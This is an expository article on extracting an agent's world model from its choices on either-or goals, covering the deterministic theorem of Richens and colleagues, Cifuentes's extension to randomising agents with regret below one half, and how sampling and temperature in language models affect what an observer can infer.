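# Recovering a world model from an agent whose choices are random, and what sampling in language models changes

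## What does it mean to read a world model off an agent's choices?

A world model describes how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Designers sometimes build one in by hand, such as the rules of chess in a chess program, and anyone can then inspect it. Other systems are designed to learn to act without one, and researchers have long disputed whether they end up with one anyway. An observer can look for a world model inside the system, for example in a neural network's activations. The observer can also, without looking inside, give the agent many goals, record its choices, and infer what environment would make those choices sensible.

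In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a world model can be recovered from the choices of any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of goals. They assumed that the agent never randomises, so it always takes the same action given the same goal and situation. Language models usually break that assumption, because they sample their outputs. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) asked whether randomising could let an agent do well without learning its environment. That question is unclear until several terms are defined.

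### The terms, with one robot

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a maintenance robot. A machine has broken down, and the robot can either repair it or fetch an engineer. The *state* is the situation at a given moment (machine broken, robot beside it), and the *actions* are the moves open to the robot. A *transition probability*, written p, is the chance that action a taken in state s leads to state s′. Here it is the chance that an attempted repair leaves the machine working. Say that p is 0.7, that the search for an engineer succeeds with probability 0.6, and that the robot has time for only one of the two. (These numbers are invented, and a real repair would take many steps.)

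The *dynamics* of the environment are the transition probabilities for all states and actions. Richens and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the full state, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the dynamics never change.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from what has happened so far. A policy that gives probabilities is a *stochastic policy*. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) treats stochastic policies as the standard case and a deterministic policy as the special case that puts all the probability on one action. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as input, so the same robot behaves differently when someone asks it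 to sweep the floor. Goals can be sequences, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the *goal depth*. The robot's task of repairing the machine or alerting an engineer is an *either-or goal*, because the robot can meet it in two incompatible ways, and its first action shows which one it has chosen.

*Regret*, written δ, measures how far the agent falls short. An agent has regret at most δ if, for every goal in the set under study,

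chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

The robot does best by always repairing, which succeeds with probability 0.7. If it always fetches the engineer, it succeeds with probability 0.6, about 14% below the best. If it repairs four times in five and fetches otherwise, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68, about 3% below the best. So an agent can choose somewhat randomly and still have low regret, and how randomly depends on the gap between the options' success probabilities.

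People use the term *world model* loosely. Zhu lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among its meanings, and notes that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean an estimate of all the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error. A representation of the present state alone, such as the current position on a game board, does not qualify. Under this definition, the agent need not consult the estimate when it acts. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes the dynamics, but they are explicit that they do not claim the agent plans with them.

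### Working backwards

Planning computes a policy from a world model and a goal. If repair works 70% of the time and the engineer search 60%, a planner selects repair for the robot. Two other kinds of inference each solve for a different one of these three. Inverse reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning that mostly studies human behaviour, infers what somebody wants from what they do and how their world works. Extraction, the procedure that Richens and colleagues introduced, infers how the world works from the agent's policy and its goal.

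| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | world model and goal | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | world model and policy | goal |
| Extraction | policy and goal | world model |

In the robot's case, extraction goes like this. An observer knows the goal and knows that the engineer search succeeds with probability 0.6, but does not know p. The robot always repairs. If its regret is zero, p must be at least 0.6, since otherwise it would have gone for the engineer. If its regret may be as high as 0.1, the conclusion weakens to p ≥ 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. One choice thus yields one inequality, and the observer needs further goals, with better or worse alternatives to repair, to close in on p from both sides. (In the real procedure Richens and colleagues build both branches of the either-or goal from the same unknown transition, so the observer needs no outside figure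 like the 0.6.)

Recovering a world model from an agent's choices requires seeing the agent pursue many goals. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the parallel problem in economics, where the analyst watches people choose and tries to recover their preferences and beliefs. They write the policy as a function of the rewards, the weight on future rewards, and the transition probabilities, then ask whether that function can be inverted. It can't be without further assumptions, and a count of unknowns suggests why. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that depends only on the current state consists of 80 free numbers (four independent probabilities in each state), while the table of transition probabilities has 2,000 entries. Each new goal gives the analyst another policy to observe, while the transition probabilities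 stay the same.

An observer who sees the agent pursue only one goal can also arrive at a degenerate answer. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer people's beliefs about dynamics from their actions, and they point out that actions on a single task are consistent with the belief that every action leads straight to the target. Under that belief, any action looks sensible. Several tasks with different targets rule it out, because the same action cannot lead straight to all of them. Richens and colleagues note a parallel requirement in inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer must see the agent's optimal policy in several environments to determine the reward function fully.

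### How a language model makes a choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a step-by-step account. The network reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If option i has score zᵢ, then

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

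where the sum runs over all options and T is the *decoding temperature*. Finally a separate piece of software, the decoder, draws a token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a prompt describes the robot's predicament and asks for a one-word answer, and only two tokens have any real chance: "repair" with a score of 2 and "fetch" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the model answers "repair" with probability e² / (e² + e¹), which is about 0.73, and "fetch" with probability 0.27. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles both scores, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, because the odds of "repair" over "fetch" are exp(gap / T), or 2.7 to 1 at T = 1 and 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. *Greedy decoding*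 implements this limit by always picking the top-scoring token.

The network did the same computation at both temperatures. The policy, as defined above, therefore belongs to the network and the decoder together, and changing T changes the policy without changing what the network has learned. An observer who sees odds of 7.4 to 1 and does not know T cannot tell a gap of 1 at T = 0.5 from a gap of 2 at T = 1. A gap in scores also need not correspond to a gap in the chances of success. Answers of several tokens involve several draws, and temperature affects them in a less simple way.

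### What the observer gets to see

A deterministic agent always gives the same reply to a goal, so an observer needs to see that reply only once. With a stochastic agent, the observer may have the exact choice probabilities, repeated samples, or a single run, which provide different amounts of information. The difference matters in the robot example, where the engineer search stays at 0.6 and the robot's regret is at most 0.1.

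If the observer knows that the robot repairs with probability exactly 0.8, its chance of success is 0.8p + 0.12. This has to reach 0.54, so p is at least 0.525, which is only slightly weaker than the bound of 0.54 for a robot that always repairs. Now suppose the observer has only seen 80 repairs in 100 choices. The true probability of repair is probably between 0.72 and 0.88, so the bound on p falls to about 0.52, with a small risk of being wrong. Finally, suppose the observer has seen only one choice, and it was a repair. Then p could be zero. A robot that fetches the engineer with probability 0.9 and otherwise attempts a repair that can't succeed still has a 0.54 chance of success, which is within its permitted regret, and the observer may have seen one of those attempts.

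Cifuentes's proof compares the exact probabilities that the agent gives to the two branches of an either-or goal. A language model computes such probabilities, but often only whoever runs the model can see them. Anyone can read them from an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some commercial interfaces return them for a few of the most likely tokens and others return none. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) counted 710 model endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of these, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities, and the providers capped the list at between 5 and 20 tokens.

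Reasoning models add a difficulty that no interface can remove. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the answer probabilities are conditional on that particular reasoning, as *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) points out. The policy's overall choice probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token texts, so it is infeasible to compute that average by listing them all.

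The remaining option is to estimate the agent's probabilities by sampling. A *query* is one goal put to the agent, and a *sample* is one choice drawn in reply. The observer can repeat a query and count how often each choice appears. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested this on OLMo-7B, an open model whose true probabilities were available for comparison. The estimates correlated with them at 0.71 with one sample per text, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. For present purposes, these correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they describe agreement across a huge collection of texts. For any single text, an estimate from sixteen samples can only be a multiple of one sixteenth.

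The observer may also be unable to set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a caller sets. OpenAI offers no way to turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, and LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to many models, lists that model as accepting no temperature while it reasons. Callers of these models therefore cannot return to the deterministic case by requesting greedy decoding.

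A single run is the weakest evidence, and it is often all an observer has for a deployed agent. A run may contain hundreds of choices, but each follows a different history, so the observer never sees two draws from the same distribution. Hydari and Iqbal add that one early difference can change the rest of the run, and they recommend judging deployed agents by success rates and variation across many runs.

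The first question is which of these kinds of access still make the transition probabilities *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of that kind would determine them uniquely. The second is how many queries and samples it takes to estimate them closely.

### True dynamics and believed dynamics

So far the robot has been right about its own skill. Suppose instead that the true p is 0.5, because the spare parts are worn, and that the robot's internal estimate is 0.9. It always repairs. An observer who assumes regret of at most 0.1 still concludes that p ≥ 0.54, which is true of the robot's estimate but false of the machine.

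The error comes from assuming *competence*, which means that the agent really does succeed nearly as often as any agent could. A robot that passes up a 0.6 chance of success for a 0.5 chance doesn't meet this standard, because its regret is one sixth. Richens and colleagues show that extraction yields the true dynamics when the agent is competent. They also describe a variant that assumes *consistency*, which means that the agent's policy is nearly as good as any other when the probabilities of success are calculated from the agent's own model, whatever the real environment does. The procedure and the error bound are the same, but the output is the agent's subjective model.

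An observer can sometimes check the competence assumption from outside. For example, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on some goal has regret of at most 5% on it, whatever the optimum is. But if even the best policy often fails, the observer can't work out the regret without already knowing the environment's dynamics. The consistency assumption already assumes that the agent has a world model, so nobody can use it to prove that there is one. Richens and colleagues make a related objection to older results such as Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if it held particular beliefs and preferences. It may be possible to fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random, and an observer would learn nothing about the agent's environment from them.

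For human behaviour, the believed dynamics are often the more interesting target. Reddy and colleagues cite the finding that people underestimate inertia when they judge how a projectile will move. They treat a person's mistakes as near-optimal actions in the world as that person imagines it, plus some randomness, which they model with the same softmax form that language models use. Economists more often avoid the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and mention professional tennis as a case where researchers could do without it. The server's goal is fairly clear (to win the game), so with some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, researchers can infer from where players serve how they think each direction affects their chances.

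## How does the extraction work when the agent never randomises?

*General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) builds both branches of the either-or goal from a single unknown transition.

Suppose an attempted repair fixes the machine with probability p = 0.35, and the observer wants to find this number. The observer gives the robot a goal that requires it to attempt the repair 20 times, each time on a broken machine. Before it starts, the robot must turn left or right. If it turns left, it meets the goal if at most 7 attempts succeed, and if it turns right, more than 7 must succeed. The robot cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so a competent robot chooses the direction that requires the more likely outcome. The observer notes the turn, replaces the 7 with another number, and repeats the test.

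### The either-or goal

The observer picks a transition (action a in state s leading to state s′), a number of trials n and a threshold k. One branch of the either-or goal requires at most k successes in n trials, and the other requires more than k. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes the agent's first action as a one-shot commitment. Any two different actions can mark the two branches.

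The marker action is the first sub-goal. Each trial adds two more. The agent must eventually reach s and take action a there, then arrive in s′ (a success) or in some other state (a failure). So n trials give a goal depth of 2n + 1, which is 41 for the robot's 20 trials. In the formal language that Richens and colleagues use, each sequence of sub-goals must specify which trials succeed. "At most 7 of 20" is therefore a list of 137,980 sequences joined by "or", and "more than 7 of 20" is a list of the other 910,596.

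The assumptions about the environment matter here. Because the agent can get from any state to any other, it can always go back to s for another trial. Richens and colleagues prove that it can do so with certainty. From every state, some action has a positive chance of bringing the agent a step closer to s, and a step that goes wrong costs only time. The goals have no deadline, so lost time doesn't count against the agent. And because the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the dynamics never change, every trial succeeds with the same probability p whatever happened before. The number of successes, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

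P(X = r) = [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

The best possible success probability is P(X ≤ k) for an agent that commits to "at most k" and P(X > k) for one that commits to "more than k". These are the two tails of the same distribution, so they add up to 1, and p is the only property of the environment that affects them.

### The switching point

The "more than k" branch is safer when the threshold k is low, and the "at most k" branch is safer when k is high. The probabilities for p = 0.35 and n = 20 are as follows.

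| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better turn | Regret of the other turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.956 | right | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.882 | right | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | right | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | right | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | left | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | left | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.878 | 0.122 | left | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.053 | left | 0.94 |

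An optimal robot turns right for every threshold up to 6 and left from 7 onwards, so its *switching point*, the threshold at which its preferred branch changes, is 7. This is the median of X, the smallest number that X is at or below at least half the time. The median of a binomial distribution lies within 1 of its mean, np, so dividing the switching point by n gives roughly p. Richens and colleagues first subtract ½ from the switching point k and estimate p as (k − ½)/n. Here that gives 6.5/20 = 0.325, compared with the true value of 0.35.

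An optimal robot would switch at 7 for any p between about 0.328 and 0.377, so the replies narrow p down to a window about 1/20 wide. No analysis of the same replies could narrow it further. The estimate of 0.325 falls just below the window because the half step comes from an approximation meant for large n, while the plain ratio 7/20 falls near the middle. The two estimates differ by 1/(2n), which soon becomes negligible as n grows.

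### Where the proof uses determinism

So far the robot has been optimal. For an agent with regret up to δ, the observer has to allow for some wrong turns, and here the proof relies in two places on the agent never randomising.

One step that relies on determinism is calculating the agent's chance of success. A deterministic agent takes only one branch, left or right, so the agent's chance of success is at most the tail probability of that branch. If the agent turned left only 80% of the time, its chance of success would be a weighted average over both branches.

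The other place is the interpretation of the reply. If a deterministic agent turns left at threshold k, the observer can conclude that

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k),

and if it turns right, the same holds with the two tails exchanged. A single reply from a randomising agent would not justify this inference, since it could be one of the agent's rare hopeless choices.

(A deterministic policy appears in the proof in one more role, as a reliable way of getting back to s. That policy is part of the calculation of the best possible chance of success, so it places no restriction on the agent under study.)

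### The error bound

At the switching point k, the agent turns right at threshold k − 1 and left at threshold k. Combining the two inequalities shows that P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This bound is ½ when δ = 0, so k is a median. It falls to ⅓ when δ = 0.5 and 1/11 when δ = 0.9. When δ > 0, the switching point may differ from the median, but it can't be far out in either tail.

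Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a distance. It limits how far from the mean a value can lie when the tail beyond it still holds a given amount of probability. Here it implies that the switching point lies within √(np(1 − p)) / √(1 − δ) of the mean, where √(np(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of X. Dividing by n gives the bound for the estimate k/n:

error ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

In their Theorem 1, Richens and colleagues write the same bound in terms of the goal depth N = 2n + 1, as √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ). For an optimal robot with 20 trials, the bound is 0.107, much larger than the errors in the example.

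The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the outcome of a trial varies. It is largest at p = ½ and falls to zero when the transition is impossible or certain, where the procedure recovers p exactly. But the procedure can miss rare transitions. With 20 trials, an optimal agent prefers "at most 0 successes" whenever p is below about 3.4%, and the observer then estimates p as zero. Even a small error bound can exceed the probability of a rare transition. For p = 0.01 and 20 trials, the bound is 0.022. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, may never have had to learn some of its environment's unlikely transitions.

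The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many trials halve it. Richens and colleagues derive a faster rate for small δ and large n, where the error has two parts. One is proportional to 1/n and comes from the spacing of the thresholds, since k can only move in whole steps. The other is proportional to δ/√n and comes from the band of thresholds around the median where the agent loses less than δ by choosing wrongly.

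The factor 1 − δ is the most surprising, because it implies that any regret below 1 will do if n is large enough. The last column of the table shows why. A robot with regret of at most 0.25 cannot afford a wrong turn at any threshold, so it has to switch at 7. With δ = 0.5 it may switch at 6, 7 or 8. With δ = 0.9, a very poor robot, it may switch anywhere from 4 to 10, and the estimate could be anything from 0.175 to 0.475. But wrong turns become more costly as the number of trials grows, because the worse branch soon has almost no chance of success. With 2,000 trials, even the robot with δ = 0.9 has to switch at a threshold that puts k/n within about 0.015 of the truth. A deterministic agent that takes the wrong turn gets nothing from the better branch, so it can't hedge. (Cifuentes needs δ below ½ for agents that can.)

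### Why one-step agents reveal nothing

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless for goals of depth 1, where N − 1 is zero. That could be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues examine the case separately. They prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", its choices still allow each transition probability to be anything from 0 to 1.

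Suppose the robot's goal is to have the machine working at the next step, and it attempts a repair instead of waiting. The observer learns that repairing is at least as likely as waiting to produce a working machine. The two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. From one-step goals, the observer can learn only which action is better for a given target, not how likely either action is to reach it.

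The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. The conclusion doesn't depend on this extreme case. Any environment can be changed so that 99% of the time a fixed lottery determines the next state, regardless of the action, and 1% of the time everything works as before. For any set of target states, each action's chance of success is then a hundredth of its old value plus a constant that is the same for every action. The ranking of the actions is unchanged, so the agent's choices are still optimal, but p can take almost any value depending on the lottery.

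The either-or goal supplies the missing scale because both of its branches depend on the same p and the observer chooses the threshold k. Even with a single trial (n = 1, k = 0), which gives a goal of depth 3, an optimal agent's first action shows whether p is above or below ½.

### Simpler goals and sharper ones

The either-or goal above requires the agent to weigh up about a million sequences of outcomes. Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure, Algorithm 2, whose goals contain just two sequences, a streak of successes and a streak of failures. The observer first finds out whether p is above ½. For the robot it is below, so the observer offers a choice between 20 failures in a row and k successes in a row, and raises k until the robot prefers the failures. Twenty failures in a row have probability 0.65²⁰, about 0.00018. Eight successes in a row are slightly more likely (0.00023)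 and nine are less likely (0.00008), so an optimal robot switches at k = 9. The observer then solves x^8.5 = (1 − x)^20, which gives an estimate of 0.356 for p.

Richens and colleagues say this simpler method has weaker error bounds. Cifuentes later proved that, with streak goals of this kind, the error for a deterministic agent with δ below ½ shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. However, both branches almost always fail. The robot would meet its goal about twice in 10,000 attempts, so an observer could hardly check its regret by counting its successes.

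Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, take a different route and pit "exactly r successes" against "exactly r + 1 successes". The ratio of the two binomial probabilities is simple, and an optimal agent prefers the higher count whenever p is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1). The robot with 20 trials prefers 7 successes to 6, because 0.35 exceeds 7/21, and prefers 7 to 8, because 0.35 is less than 8/21. Lu and colleagues take the middle of that interval, 7.5/21, or about 0.357. They prove that for δ below ½ the error is at most

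1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + p(1 − p) × δ / (1 − 2δ).

For a nearly optimal agent this is a large improvement. With p = 0.35, 100 trials and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.007, against 0.048 from the original theorem. But the second term doesn't contain n, so with δ = 0.2 the bound never falls below 0.076, however many trials the goal includes. The original bound is already lower than that at 50 trials. This follows from the choice of goals. A change in p multiplies the odds between two neighbouring counts by the same factor whatever n is, whereas with tails, extra trials make the better branch overwhelmingly likely. Exact counts are therefore a better test than tails for a nearly optimal agent, but a worse one for a mediocre agent.

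### Counting the queries

The observer needs only a deterministic agent's first action for each query, so the agent doesn't have to carry out the 20 trials and the observer doesn't have to give it the same goal twice.

Algorithm 1, the procedure from the proof, tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the agent switches, which takes at most n queries per transition and seven for the robot. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search is much quicker. The observer starts in the middle and halves the remaining range after each reply. For the robot, the observer would try thresholds 10, 5, 8, 7 and 6. Five queries are always enough when n = 20.

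An agent with some regret might alternate between left and right near the median, but a binary search still works. The search always ends at two neighbouring thresholds, where the agent turned right at the lower one and left at the upper one, and the error bound uses only those two replies.

For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and so 2,000 transition probabilities, the totals are:

| Trials per goal | Linear scan, at most | Binary search, at most |
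|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
| 100 | 200,000 queries | 14,000 queries |
| 600 | 1,200,000 queries | 20,000 queries |

With a linear search, the total grows in proportion to n × (number of actions) × (number of states)², which matches Nayebi's count of the goals that the proof uses. With a binary search, extra precision adds little to the total, which depends mainly on the number of states. The probabilities for each state and action add up to 1, so the observer could skip one in every 20 and find it by subtraction, but the errors in the other 19 would add up in the result.

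Theorem 1 assumes low regret on every goal up to a given depth, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But Richens and colleagues say their proof uses only n of these goals for each transition, so it requires competence only on those.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler procedure, Algorithm 2, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents gathered experience by acting at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. That is 5 to 100 tries of each action in each state, on average. The researchers trained ten agents for each length of training and compared the recovered transition probabilities with the true ones. A selection of the mean errors:

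| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

More experience helped throughout, but deeper goals soon stopped helping. Going from depth 100 to depth 600 lowered the mean error by at most 0.002 at any length of training. This is probably because deeper goals bring the observer's estimate closer to what the agent believes, and the agent's beliefs were inaccurate because it had seen so little.

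These agents planned with an explicit learned model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and answered a query by working out which branch those estimates made more likely. Algorithm 2 used only the agents' choices, but the model it recovered was one the researchers had built in. The experiment is good evidence that extraction works on imperfect agents. The claim that an agent trained without a model ends up containing one rests on the theorem, because the experiment doesn't test it.

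The agents broke the theorem's main assumption. At every length of training and every goal depth, they had a regret of 1 on some goals, which makes the error bound infinite. An invented example shows how this can happen without ruining the estimate. Suppose an action works with probability 0.8, but it has worked all five times the agent tried it, so the agent believes it always works. Given the choice, the agent will aim for 100 successes in a row rather than a single failure. The streak has a chance of about 2 in 10 billion, and the failure has a chance of 0.2. The agent's regret is therefore practically 1, even though its belief about the action's success probability is off by only 0.2.

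Average regret predicted the error better. For each length of training, Richens and colleagues estimated the greatest goal depth at which the agents' average regret stayed within 0.04. The mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that assumes only low average regret over the either-or goals.

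### Agents that are competent only in places

Lu and colleagues argue that it is wrong to assume a single δ for all goals. They consider deterministic agents whose action depends only on the goal and the present state, and prove that if such an agent falls short of the optimum on even one goal, it will exceed any δ below 1 on some deeper goal. The deeper goal repeats the weak one. An agent whose chance of success on a goal is 5% below the best possible has less than half the best possible chance of achieving it 14 times in sequence, and the ratio falls towards zero with further repetitions. Only a perfect agent of this kind can therefore satisfy the theorem's assumption at every depth with a fixed δ. This undercuts the idea that an observer could recover the environment exactly from a very poor agent by using deep enough goals. It matters less for the proof itself, which needs low regret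 only on the either-or goals.

They propose checking the agent's competence one transition at a time and trusting the recovered probability only where the agent passes. In their test, again with 20 states, 5 actions and ten agents that planned with learned models, the error on transitions that passed fell as the goals got deeper, while the error on unfiltered transitions stayed high at every depth. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

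The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or logged data, to compare with the agent's choices. An observer who has that number doesn't need to extract it, so the method is useful for showing where an agent's implied model is accurate.

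## Does the result survive when the agent randomises?

Cifuentes proved that the result survives when the agent randomises, provided the agent's regret is below ½. The observer offers the same either-or goals as before, but now records the probability that the robot turns left at each threshold k. The switching point is now the threshold at which left becomes the more likely turn. The observer can still use it to estimate p with an error of order 1/√n.

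The theorem assumes these probabilities are known exactly. An observer who only has samples must estimate the probabilities, which adds an error that the theorem doesn't cover.

### What a mixed choice implies

Suppose that "at most k" is the better branch, and that its best possible chance of success is ½ + ε. The other branch then has a best chance of ½ − ε. If the robot turns left with probability q, its chance of success is at most

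q(½ + ε) + (1 − q)(½ − ε).

Regret of at most δ means that this is at least (1 − δ)(½ + ε). Solving for q gives Cifuentes's key inequality:

q ≥ 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

So the robot takes the wrong turn with probability at most δ/2 + δ/(4ε). Nayebi derives a more general form of this relation. For any two branches, the regret equals the probability of choosing the worse one, times the difference between their chances of success, divided by the larger chance. This is exact if the agent does as well as possible after its first choice, and otherwise the regret is higher.

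When the branches are almost equally good, ε is close to zero and the inequality allows any mixture. When one branch is certain to succeed, ε is ½ and the limit on wrong turns is simply δ. For the running example (p = 0.35, n = 20) and a regret of at most 0.2, the permitted probabilities are:

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Permitted probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.118 | 0 to 0.23 |
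| 5 | 0.245 | 0 to 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.41 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.71 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.878 | 0.77 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.79 to 1 |

The robot must favour the right turn up to threshold 5 and the left turn from threshold 8 onwards. At 6 and 7 it may favour either, so its switching point is 6, 7 or 8. Its preference may also flip back and forth in this range, so Cifuentes takes the switching point to be the threshold just after the last one at which right is at least as likely as left. In general, the robot may favour either turn as long as ε is at most δ/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.125 here.

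The rest of the proof resembles the deterministic one. At the switching point, P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k) are both at least (1 − 2δ)/(2 − 2δ). Cifuentes then replaces Chebyshev's inequality with Bernstein's, which is sharper for small tails. The result is

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[(2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

(Cifuentes's estimate is the threshold just below the switching point, divided by n. It differs from the earlier (k − ½)/n by half a step.)

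| Regret δ | Possible switching points, randomising robot | Possible switching points, deterministic robot | Error bound, 20 trials | Error bound, 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 to 8 | 7 | 0.232 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | 5 to 9 | 6 to 8 | 0.312 | 0.021 |
| 0.49 | 3 to 11 | 6 to 8 | 0.480 | 0.032 |

With 20 trials and δ = 0.49, we can't estimate p well from the robot's choices. The estimate (k − ½)/20 could be anything from 0.125 to 0.525, and the guarantee is even weaker. With 2,000 trials, we can estimate p to within about 0.03 from the same robot's choices. L grows only logarithmically as δ approaches ½, so even at δ = 0.4999 the bound for 2,000 trials is 0.047.

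Cifuentes interprets the weaker bound as a trade-off: an agent can avoid learning exactly which strategy is best by mixing several. The paper compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where the randomised Miller–Rabin test relies on fairly elementary facts about modular arithmetic and the deterministic AKS algorithm draws on deeper mathematics. The analogy is loose, because the theorem limits what an observer can conclude. It doesn't show that randomising agents know less, since a robot that knows p perfectly may still randomise.

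### Why the limit is one half

If the robot flips a fair coin at every threshold, its chance of success is half of P(X ≤ k) plus half of P(X > k), which is always ½. No agent can succeed with probability above 1, so the robot's regret is never more than ½. The robot needs no information about p to achieve this, and its choices reveal nothing about p.

A deterministic robot can't hedge like this, which is why the theorem of Richens and colleagues works for any regret below 1.

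Richer goals can't remove the limit, which Cifuentes attributes to the proof's use of goals with two alternatives. The argument for this is not in the paper. Suppose two environments have the same states and actions, but p is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. The agent flips a coin at the start and then follows the best policy for one environment or the other. In either environment it picks the right policy half the time, so its chance of achieving any goal, however complicated, is at least half the best possible. Its behaviour is the same in both environments, so any estimate of p based on that behaviour must be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them. An observer might work out that the environment is one of these two, but not which one.

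### How noisy can an agent be?

Regret of 0.2 or 0.4 is hard to picture as an amount of noise. A common model of noisy choice applies the softmax function to the value of each option. If value here means the chance of success, the probability of turning left is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [P(X ≤ k) − P(X > k)])).

The *choice sensitivity* β measures how strongly differences in value affect the agent's choice probabilities. At β = 0 the agent chooses each option with equal probability, and as β grows its choices approach those of an optimal agent.

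At β = 1 the robot is so noisy that it picks a branch certain to fail 27% of the time, even when the other branch is certain to succeed. Nayebi's relation still implies that its regret on these goals is at most about 0.28, provided that its later moves add no regret. It reaches this maximum when the better branch has a 0.9 chance of success. The maximum regret falls to about 0.09 at β = 5 and about 0.05 at β = 10. Any positive β keeps the regret below ½.

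This assumes that the robot chooses only between the two turns. If the softmax covered five actions, including three that satisfy neither branch, the regret at β = 1 could reach 0.60. The theorem would then guarantee nothing, although the robot would still favour the better of the two turns.

The softmax robot also does better than the theorem requires. It favours the better branch at every threshold, so its switching point is exactly 7, the same as an optimal robot's. The theorem must also cover agents whose permitted errors are as misleading as possible.

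Nayebi proposes a different estimator, which adds up the probabilities of turning right over all thresholds, subtracts ½ and divides by n, without using a switching point. For an optimal robot the sum is 7 and the estimate is 0.325, as before. For the softmax robot with β = 1 the estimate is 0.42, because the robot takes wrong turns at many more thresholds above the switching point than below it. More trials don't remove this error, and the estimate settles at about 0.43. This is consistent with Nayebi's error bound, which includes a term that doesn't shrink as n grows and is at least as large as the average regret.

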